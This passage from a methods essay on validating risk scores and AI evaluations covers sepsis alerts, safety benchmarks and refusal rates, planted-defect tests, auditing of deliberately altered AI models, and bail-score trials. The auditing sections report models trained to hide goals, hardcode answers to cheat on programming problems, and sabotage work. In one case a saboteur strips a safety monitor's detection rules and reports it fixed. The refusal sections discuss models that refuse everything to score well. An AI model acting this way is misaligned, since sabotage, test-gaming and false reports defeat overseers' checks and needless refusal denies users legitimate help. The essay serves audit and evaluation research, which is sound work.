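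In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then ran the timing test on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They compared three periods, using each patient's highest score in each one. The first was the whole stay, and the second ended when the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The third ended at the same point, or earlier if a clinician had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that somebody suspected sepsis.

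| Scores counted | Area under curve | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The base rate of sepsis was 4.9%, so in the last row an alert did not help doctors predict who would develop it. The figures imply that the model flagged about a fifth of patients who would develop sepsis and about a fifth of everybody else.

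Clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria in 85% of sepsis cases, and the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Counting only scores from before the blood culture order reduced the area under the curve the most, to 0.53, while the same cut-off for fluids left it at 0.61. Doctors may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so we would expect this result if the model was picking up their suspicion.

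Some of the drop may have occurred because the model had less data early on. The median sepsis patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, and 79 by the time the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Between the second and third periods, its area fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Roughly 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop could therefore come from having earlier and sparser data, and the remaining 0.06 suggests that the score relied on doctors' orders. The exact split matters little to a hospital, because on either explanation the score gave no useful warning before staff had acted. Even in the second period, Epic's model barely beat the simple baseline.

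This time Epic replied, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), that other organisations had published good results using the same model with different workflows, including 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Epic's reply is about how hospitals use the model and the Michigan results are about its scores, so they could both be right. Deaths might fall after a hospital installs sepsis alerts because staff begin to check for sepsis more often. That would be a good reason to keep the programme, but it wouldn't show that the score picks out the right patients.

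By then Epic had rebuilt the model. The 2022 version uses decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Its labels follow Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. That definition didn't exist when Epic developed the first version, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. The new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, a test that the old version had failed.

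False alarms remain a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, precision was between 13% and 26%. That threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital can't simply use another hospital's threshold. The test also left out 10 to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour and before a blood count was available.

The labels are a more serious problem. As the study applied it, Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected counts as not having it. The alerts were also live during the test, and an alert may have prompted the orders that led to a patient being labelled septic. Wong and colleagues reply that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. This is fairly reassuring about how many patients got the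 label, but less reassuring about which patients did. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and over 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

General capability is a confounder in tests of AI models. Stronger models do better on most tests, including many with "safety" in their names. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) measured this by correlating many models' results on safety benchmarks with a capability score for each model. They calculated that score from the models' results on ordinary capability benchmarks, using the first principal component (the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models).

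Scores on several safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including those on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. A model that knows more will avoid more misconceptions even if it is no more honest. Scores on benchmarks of social bias and sycophancy correlated much less with capability. On a test of hazardous knowledge the correlation was negative, and more capable models appeared more dangerous. The paper's title refers to the worry that a developer can make a model more capable in the usual way and then present the better benchmark result as progress on safety.

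A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability may still measure safety. Stronger models may really be safer in some respects, for example because they understand instructions better. As with code size, it is more informative to compare two models of similar capability, one of which has had extra safety training. If the two models score about the same, either the training had no effect or the benchmark is measuring something else.

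Some of the same researchers addressed the problem in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) with a better design that separates honesty from knowledge. They first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it takes to be true, then pressure it to state the opposite. Only a contradiction between the two answers counts as a lie, so a model that is sincerely mistaken isn't penalised. Larger models gave more accurate answers but weren't more honest, which is the pattern one would hope to see from a test that separates the two.

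Another approach is to compare benchmark results with behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how often models respected warnings in a test and in production. Models that did better in the test tended to do better in production too, although some respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. The test therefore seems more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often one will misbehave. Even the ranking might partly reflect capability, since a stronger model could do better in both settings.

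Faults like these are common in language-model benchmarks. In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks had no agreed definition of what they were meant to measure, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

Benchmarks of biological risk have a different weakness, which Messick described as leaving out part of the attribute. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined what eight AI developers had published. One common test, ProtocolQA, puts errors into public laboratory protocols and asks the model to find them, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure*, adds that spotting a planted error isn't direct evidence that a model can help someone whose experiment has failed.

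Ho and Berg conclude that a low score on such benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because the benchmarks don't test hands-on skill or access to a laboratory. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, since the company couldn't rule the risk out. This illustrates Kane's point, because the evidence was too weak to show that the model was dangerous but strong enough to justify a precaution.

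### Refusal rates

The refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, is easy to measure, but a model can get a perfect rate by refusing everything. Suppose a test has 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. Model A refuses all 1,000. Model B refuses 475 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones. A has the higher refusal rate, 100% to 95%, although it is useless. Peirce's measure subtracts the share of harmless requests refused from the refusal rate, so A scores 1 − 1 = 0 and B scores 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93.

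Refusals can also make a model look more accurate than it is on factual questions. In a joint exercise with Anthropic in August 2025, OpenAI found that some of Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models make up facts. This avoided wrong answers but limited the models' usefulness. A model that answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 15 wrong makes fewer errors than one that answers all 100 and gets 25 wrong, but half of its answers are wrong, compared with a quarter for the other model. A fair report gives both the share of questions answered and the error rate among those answers.

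Counting needless refusals still isn't enough when refusing is itself the harm. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety test should check whether the model did the right thing with a given input. The guidance uses suicide and self-harm as an example, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refuses every question on these topics would do well on a refusal test but leave a person in crisis without support or directions to human help. Because a higher refusal rate means a worse model here, adjusting the threshold can't fix the problem, and somebody has to judge what the reply says.

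It also matters whether a score counts messages or conversations, because people often get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually. A model that refuses four messages and answers the fifth has a refusal rate of 80% but has still provided the information. According to Kumari, Anthropic's method fails a model if it responds inappropriately at any point in the conversation.

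## Testing a score with planted defects

The size tool beat the base rate because large changes contain more bugs. To test whether the bugs themselves raise a score, a team can deliberately add one to a change and see whether the score changes. The team then knows the correct label and the defect's exact location without waiting for an outage.

### How to plant a defect

The team starts with changes it has good reason to think are sound and makes two copies of each. One copy gets a single defect, such as a deleted permission check. The other gets a harmless edit of about the same size in the same place, such as the same check written in an equivalent way. Someone who didn't make the edits confirms that the defect is real and the other edit is harmless. The team then shuffles the copies, removes anything that reveals which is which, and runs the tool on them. The team counts a catch only if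 the tool identifies the planted defect.

Hiding the answers matters even when the grader is software. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), a study of AI code review, describes a test for a language-model grader in which the items' names gave away the answers. A perfect result could have come from reading the names, so Kwon discarded the test and rebuilt it with neutral names in random order.

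Suppose a team makes 100 pairs from large changes and runs two tools on them. One responds imperfectly to bugs, and the other is the size tool, which flags a random 20% of large changes.

| Result for each pair | Tool that responds to bugs | Size tool (on average) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flags both copies | 15 | 4 |
| Flags only the defective copy | 55 | 16 |
| Flags only the harmless copy | 5 | 16 |
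| Flags neither | 25 | 64 |

The tool that responds to bugs flags 70 defective copies and 20 harmless ones, so planting a defect raises the chance of a flag by 50 percentage points. The size tool flags 20 of each, so planting a defect doesn't change the chance of a flag. Without the harmless copies, the team might have concluded that the size tool detects 20% of defects.

Field data can't show as clearly whether a score responds to defects, because buggy changes also differ from sound ones in size, author and the history of the files they touch. In this test, both copies share those traits, and the team decides which one gets the bug. If the tool then flags mostly the defective copies, the defects are causing the flags. This is the causal sense of validity that Borsboom and colleagues proposed. The harmless edit in the other copy helps rule out the possibility that the tool is reacting to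 any recent edit, or to clumsy editing.

### A strict reviewer of scientific code

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system whose AI agents write their own tools for analysing X-ray telescope data. Each new tool has to pass automatic checks and then a code review by a language model, normally from a different company than the model that wrote the tool. To test this process, Zhou prepared 65 changes with a planted defect, such as invented data, an angle with the wrong sign or a test that can't fail, and 69 changes without one.

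The automatic checks stopped 18 of the 65 defects and none of the 69 controls. The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, rejected 46 of the remaining 47 defects, so only one got through. But it also rejected 40 of the 69 controls.

A rejection is weak evidence of a defect. The reviewer rejected 98% of the defective changes it checked and 58% of the controls, so a rejection multiplies the odds of a defect by only 1.7, about as much as a flag from the size tool. An approval is far more informative because it divides those odds by about 20.

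The reasons given for the rejections distinguish the reviewer from the size tool. A reviewer that rejected 58% of changes at random would have stopped about 27 of the 47 defects, but it would rarely have named the right fault. Another language model read the reviewer's 46 rejections and judged that 44 named the planted defect. The reviewer was therefore responding to the defects, although it was also very strict.

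Some of its strictness may have been justified. Zhou compared eight models as reviewers, and the three GPT models rejected controls a total of 113 times. All 113 rejections cited inadequate tests, and most cited real weaknesses. A control has no planted defect but can still have a natural one, so 58% probably overstates the false-alarm rate. By how much depends on whether inadequate tests count as a defect.

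The eight models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 controls. The GPT models caught the most defects and rejected the most controls. Zhou chose the model that caught the most defects, reasoning that a false rejection only leads to a resubmission and another review. But repeated false rejections can use up the five submissions the system allows. In 3 of 10 trials with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the tool, it ran out of submissions with an objection still open, though some of those objections may have been right.

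Planted defects also show what a simple check responds to. Some of the automatic checks scan the text, mainly for phrases that often accompany invented data. They stopped six of the eight fabrications that contained such a phrase and none of the six that didn't. The phrase scan responds to wording, which only correlates with fabrication, and in ordinary use it was also the system's most frequent source of false rejections.

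### Errors planted in real papers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent research papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered copies. An altered copy usually contained four errors, one each in the citations, numbers, mathematics and general content. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might be a number that differs in the second decimal place between the abstract and the main text, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100.

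Twelve AI reviewers wrote reports on the papers, and a panel of three language models decided which errors each report had identified. The table shows the share of errors that some of the reviewers found. Skepthical is the research team's own system, which looks up cited papers and runs code to check calculations.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
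| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

A detailed prompt more than tripled Gemini's detection rate, so a sensitivity figure applies to a model with a particular prompt. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found almost no errors even in its own field. A model can write plausible reviews without finding errors, and comparing its reviews with human-written ones might not reveal this.

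For almost every system, average detection rose as errors went from subtle to blatant, as expected if the errors themselves prompt the objections. Grading errors by severity therefore gives stronger causal evidence than just counting the errors caught.

Skepthical's lead is less secure than it appears in the table. It found 70.6% of the astrophysics errors, but GPT-5.5 found 68.9% with a shorter version of the detailed prompt, and that difference could easily be chance. Skepthical's clearest advantage was in astrophysics citations, where it found 46.7% of errors and no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical is required to fetch the cited papers, while another agent that was allowed to fetch them never did.

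The clean copies raise the same difficulty as Zhou's controls. Skepthical made 106 objections to the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. Judges considered only 2.8% of the objections clearly false and the rest real or debatable faults in the original papers, so counting every objection as a false alarm would greatly overstate Skepthical's errors. This 2.8% "false-positive rate" is the share of objections that were false, so it isn't comparable with Zhou's 58%, which is the share of controls rejected.

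The design has two weaknesses. The clean copies had no harmless edits, so traces of editing might have helped the reviewers, although a catch required identifying the error itself. Also, people checked the panel's decisions about catches on only one paper.

### Eight programs, three runs each

Kwon tested several versions of an AI code-review system on eight programs with planted defects, running each version three times per program. A version that read the code once found the defect in 14 of 24 runs, while one that read it twice found it in 22. By a standard test, a gap this large would arise 1.7% of the time if the two versions were equally good (p = 0.017), which most journals would accept as significant.

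That test treats the 24 runs as independent. The table shows how many of the three runs found the defect in each program.

| Program | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One reading | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two readings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Runs on the same program mostly agree, so they add little information, and comparing whole programs is safer. Two readings did better on five programs and equally well on three. If the versions were equally good, each of the five differences would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all five going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%. This gives Kwon's corrected p-value of 0.0625, above the usual limit of 0.05. The correction also raised the p-value for another comparison, with 18 catches against 9 for an outside tool, from 0.019 to 0.109.

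Three versions began with identical prompts, yet their first readings found the defect in 14, 15 and 20 of 24 runs. The second reading added only two or three catches. Six of the eight catches separating 14 from 22 were already there after the first reading.

Kwon concludes that the design could not reveal an effect, which does not mean there is none. Suppose two readings do better on half of all programs and never do worse. A test with eight programs would detect this only about 15% of the time, while one with 15 programs would detect it 80% of the time. Running the same eight programs more often would hardly help. Zubeldia and colleagues correctly treated each paper, with all its errors, as one unit when they calculated margins of error.

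### Planting a defect in a whole model

Researchers can also plant a defect in an AI model by instructing or training a copy to behave badly in a known way, and use the unaltered model as the control.

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten altered versions of a Claude model, each with a hidden instruction that produced one quirk, such as promoting itself or growing more excitable as a conversation went on. Bloom held 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its unaltered counterpart. Neither the model running the conversations nor the grader was shown the instruction. For nine of the ten quirks, the altered model had a clearly higher share of conversations rated 7 or more.

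The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was no difference for Bloom to detect. Counting this as a miss by Bloom would have been a mistake, because the defect had not been successfully planted.

The result also depends on which model runs the conversations, because even a good grader can't rate behaviour that the conversation never brings out. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the average ratings of the excitable model and its control differed by only about 1 point, compared with about 6 points when other models did.

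Gupta and colleagues checked the grader separately by rating 40 transcripts by hand. The rank correlation between their ratings and those of Claude Opus 4.1 was 0.86, where 1 means identical order. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 0.9. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, far too few to show that the grader works for any particular behaviour. Opus was also the best of 11 graders on these transcripts, and the team had refined its prompts by studying the mistakes of Opus and one other model, so 0.86 may be slightly too high.

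A high rank correlation doesn't validate the threshold of 7 either, because it would be the same if every rating were too high. Opus and the human raters agreed best at the top and bottom of the scale, which is more reassuring.

In July 2025 Anthropic reported tests of three automated auditors on altered models. An investigator agent identified one model's secret goal in 13% of runs, and the success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many runs. Anthropic had used the same model while developing the investigator, so these rates may be too high for a new case. A second agent built tests for a named behaviour, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished altered models from unaltered ones. A third held hundreds of probing conversations and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced, so the result reflects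 the work of both.

### AuditBench and the tool-to-agent gap

A test on one model with one secret goal covers only one case, however many agents investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) adds variety with 56 altered models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour in four ways. Asking any of the models about its behaviour rarely reveals it.

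An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made 10 guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if a grader judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of investigations.

The most useful tool raised success to 58.0% by having another language model write many varied text openings for the audited model to continue. When the agent had to write the openings itself, success stayed at about 35%, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool. Another tool adjusted the audited model's internal activity to make it more honest. This lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the adjusted models' outputs often described faults the models didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

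Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool alone, by having a grader look for evidence of the hidden behaviour in its output. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. One altered model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. A tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, the agent read a clear description of growing enthusiasm and mistook it for sycophancy.

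A team should therefore test a tool together with the investigator that will use it. The size of the gap probably depends on the agent. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent might use the same tools much better.

Overall success rates also hide large differences between behaviours. Giving the agent reports from Petri, Anthropic's tool for holding and scoring many probing conversations, lowered its overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. With these reports, the agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its successes with models that put animal welfare first fell from 60 to 37. A team worried about deference would want Petri despite the lower average.

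AuditBench measures only sensitivity. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, the agent knows there is one to find, and nine wrong guesses out of ten carry no penalty. The results don't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code and monitor other AI systems, so a malicious model could harm the company from inside. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested whether its pre-release audit would detect such a model, using a mixture of altered and benign models.

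The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. They trained three copies of it to sabotage work for Anthropic by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers. One copy was trained on examples of blatant sabotage and the other two on subtler examples, though all three sometimes sabotaged openly. The researchers did not train them to hide from the audit. The two benign models were the starting version and a copy trained further on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

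Anthropic's internal version of Petri then audited all five models, producing about 2,100 transcripts for each from about 700 instructions. It scored each transcript for several kinds of bad behaviour and wrote a summary report on each model. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, was not told which models were saboteurs and had two hours to decide.

The automated results alone exposed only the blatant saboteur. Its average scores for misaligned behaviour and for sabotage were clearly raised, and its report included examples. The other two saboteurs had average scores similar to the benign models', and their reports didn't identify them as saboteurs.

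Bowman read the transcripts with the highest scores and correctly classified all five models as saboteurs or benign. In one transcript, a saboteur asked to repair a crashing safety monitor removed the monitor's detection rules and reported that it was fixed. Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. One benign model had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, but Bowman found no other clear case among the benign models.

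With only five models, someone guessing at random would get them all right once in 32 attempts, or once in ten if they knew that three were saboteurs. The transcripts are stronger evidence than the tally because they contain acts that are hard to explain as anything but sabotage. The result is good evidence that an expert using this audit can recognise an open saboteur, but much weaker evidence about how often other auditors would succeed.

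The choice of controls made the test harder and more informative. All five models misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5, so average scores would have exposed every saboteur if Sonnet 4.5 had been the control. But a rule that flagged any model scoring worse than Sonnet 4.5 would also have flagged both benign models in the test. The matched controls showed that average scores reflected general erratic behaviour as well as sabotage.

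The test was also easy because the saboteurs misbehaved even in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not extend to models that conceal their aims or recognise that they are being tested.

### Why the averages missed them

The grader had usually scored the incriminating transcripts correctly. The evidence disappeared when the system averaged the scores. Suppose a saboteur has 2,100 transcripts, of which 2,080 score 2 out of 10 and 20 score 9. Its mean is

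(2,080 × 2 + 20 × 9) / 2,100 = 2.07

compared with 2.00 for a model that always scores 2. A harmless model that scores 3 instead of 2 on 140 transcripts also has a mean of 2.07. Nobody could tell these two models apart from their averages, but one of them has committed sabotage 20 times.

Reading the 20 highest-scoring transcripts would reveal every case. Reading 20 at random would reveal at least one only about 17% of the time.

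The highest scores can mislead too, because a grader that makes occasional mistakes will score some sound transcripts high. If it wrongly gives a 9 to one sound transcript in 200, a harmless model will get about 10 false 9s in an audit of 2,100 transcripts, and more in a larger audit. A person therefore has to read the high-scoring transcripts, and running benign models through the same audit shows how many false high scores to expect.

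Averages are better for detecting faults that are slight but common. A model that scores 3 on every transcript averages one point more than a model that always scores 2, though no single transcript looks alarming. Treutlein and colleagues similarly suggest that auditors might have to look at a model's average performance across many tasks to find poor work that could pass for honest mistakes. A team should report the average, the number of transcripts above a high threshold, and what a reader found in the worst ones.

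### Are planted defects too easy?

Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones, because whoever plants a defect has to think of it first, and natural defects include ones nobody thought of. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model in one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internals, which may make it easier to audit than a model whose faults developed more diffusely. Anthropic also cautions that artificial faults may not resemble real ones, as do Zubeldia and colleagues.

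In Kwon's study, a language model judged whether review comments were true. To check the model, Kwon mixed in 206 invented comments at three intended levels of difficulty. The model rejected all of them, so the levels made no difference. Many referred to things that weren't in the code, so the model could reject those without reading closely. Kwon then made 12 harder items by slightly altering true comments, and the model rejected those too. That is better evidence, but with only 12 items, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 25%.

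Planted defects aren't always easy to find, though. In AuditBench, average success across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending only on how the researchers trained the models. Success rates can therefore differ widely between planting methods, and none of them is an estimate of sensitivity to natural defects.

The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of defects. Skepthical found 70.6% of the planted astrophysics errors, which were split about evenly among the four types. If half of all natural errors were in citations, the type it detected least often, and the rest were evenly divided, the same detection rates for each type would give about 63% overall.

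A failure is therefore more informative than a pass. Suppose a good tool has a 95% chance of passing a test with easy planted defects, and a poor tool has a 60% chance. If a team initially considers a tool equally likely to be good or poor, a pass raises the probability that it is good to only 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%. A tool that misses blatant planted errors, as OpenReviewer-8B did, is very unlikely to find subtle natural ones. But a tool can also fail because the defect wasn't successfully planted, as with Bloom's self-promotion quirk, so the team should confirm that the defect is present before rejecting the tool.

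A pass is stronger evidence if the planted defects are hard to find or come from real work. Zhou took 11 of the 65 defects from faults the reviewer had flagged in actual analyses. These are realistic, but they favour that reviewer because it had already caught faults like them. A software team can do better by replanting bugs that caused real outages, including some that its tool missed at the time. It should use only outages that occurred after the tool's training data ends, because the tool may have memorised earlier ones.

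## Testing a score as a check on human judgement

A test with planted defects can show whether a score responds to bugs, but not whether reviewers who see the score let fewer bugs through. Testing that requires measuring how the score changes their decisions. The change may be small if the score mostly rises after people already suspect a problem, as Epic's first sepsis alert did.

Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts and separates three questions: whether the score predicts what defendants will do, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide differently when they have it. So far, the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

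### When the reviewer sees the score

If reviewers see the score before they decide, it can direct their attention to the right place. Seeing it first can also bias their judgement towards the score, and the team never learns what the reviewers would have decided alone.

If reviewers record a verdict on each item before seeing the score and another afterwards, the team can count how often the score changed a decision for better or worse. This takes longer, and reviewers may be reluctant to reverse a decision they have just written down. They may also be careless the first time if they know the score is coming.

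A score can also trigger a second review without the first reviewer seeing the score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this design in *ScreenTrustCAD*, a Swedish mammography study. Two radiologists read each image without the AI's result, and any image that scored above a set level went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Because the radiologists didn't see the scores, a low score couldn't lead them to dismiss a finding.

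### Shared blind spots

Suppose a set of code changes contains 200 defects. A reviewer working alone catches 150 of them. The score catches 160, but these include only 15 of the 50 that the reviewer misses.

| | Score catches | Score misses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer catches | 145 | 5 | 150 |
| Reviewer misses | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The score's sensitivity is 80% overall but 30% on the 50 defects the reviewer missed, which are the ones where it could help. If the reviewer acts on every correct flag, the two together catch 165 of the 200 defects, or 82.5%, compared with 75% for the reviewer alone. If the score's errors had been unrelated to the reviewer's, it would have caught 40 of the 50 missed defects, and the two together would have caught 95%.

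The gain shrinks further if the reviewer overrules some correct flags. If they dismiss 5 of the 15, the total falls to 160 defects caught. The reviewer may also start to trust low scores and approve some of the 5 defects that only a person would have caught. Missing 3 of those reduces the total to 157, so a tool with 80% sensitivity has helped the reviewer catch 7 more defects.

Mammography has a real case with similar numbers. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested an AI system on old images that included 1,254 breast cancers. The system gave its highest risk score to about 80% of the cancers overall. It gave that score to 92.7% of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40.0% of the 305 interval cancers, which screening had missed and which came to light between rounds.

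Even 40% may be more than the tool could add in practice. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the screening images of 119 women with interval cancers. For 82 of the women, the radiologists found no visible sign of cancer even in hindsight. Some of those cancers probably did not show on the images, and a radiologist could easily dismiss a flag on an image that looks normal.

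To measure the 30% in the example, a team needs a set of defects that reviewers missed. It can collect these from later outages, or plant defects in changes and have reviewers check them without seeing the score. It can then run the tool on the defects the reviewers missed.

The team can measure the whole effect of the score by showing it for a random half of all changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 75% to 82.5%, the team needs about 460 defects in each half, or about 46,000 changes at a base rate of 1%. It needs far fewer if reviewers record a verdict both before and after they see the score, because each reviewer serves as their own comparison.

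### A pretrial score in Dane County

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, took part in a trial of this kind. At a first hearing, the judge either releases an arrested person on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or requires a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

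*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which clerks calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. Only one clerk knew which numbers were coming next, so prosecutors couldn't steer cases into either group. The early data cover 1,891 people and include only each person's first case in the experiment.

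It is hard to judge whether the decisions improved. A signature bond was a mistake if the person went on to commit a crime, and the records show who did. Cash bail was needless if the person would have committed no crime on a signature bond, but nobody can observe that for people who got cash bail.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses the randomisation to get around this. Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes illustrate the method.

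| | No score | Score shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

Let q be the share of people who would commit no new crime if they got a signature bond. Nobody knows q, but chance decided who was in which group, so it should be the same in both. Needless cash bail is then q minus the share who got a signature bond and committed no crime. That is q − 52.4% without the score and q − 53.1% with it. When we subtract one from the other, q cancels, and needless bail falls by 0.7 percentage points. (The 2025 article has a sign reversed in this step, but its final formula is right.)

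Mistaken releases also fell, by 1.1 points, so the total share of wrong decisions fell by about 1.7 points. With groups this size, the margin of error on that total is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between the groups, also found no significant improvement. These early data are too few to rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

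The method requires that the score affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, so it would fail if judges told people their scores and those people then behaved differently. It also assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't change how a judge decides the next case without a score. A software team would face the same problem, since reviewers may learn from the scores what to look for.

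The score influenced judges a little. Their decisions matched its recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the score and 75.5% with it. But judges gave 705 signature bonds in each group, so the score seems to have affected who got cash bail more than how many did.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would happen if the recommendation replaced the judge. Randomisation alone can't answer this, because the judge imposed cash bail on some people whom the formula would have released. They therefore calculated a range that covers every possible outcome for those people. The formula alone would have imposed more needless cash bail, but whether that makes it worse than a judge depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a mistaken release. For new crimes, the data clearly favour the judge only if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. For violent crimes, the figure in their longer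 2024 version is 0.35, so the judge does better even if a mistaken release is more than twice as bad as needless bail.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. But 28% of all people in the score group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

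Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the score didn't separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Second, cash bail may have deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect score could have prevented few crimes through bail decisions.

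It also limits what "a correct decision" means in the earlier analysis, which counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even if they would also offend on cash bail. Before testing a score on code, a team should check that its reviewers' decisions affect outcomes. If engineers override most blocks, better blocking won't reduce outages much.

### A mammography score that helped

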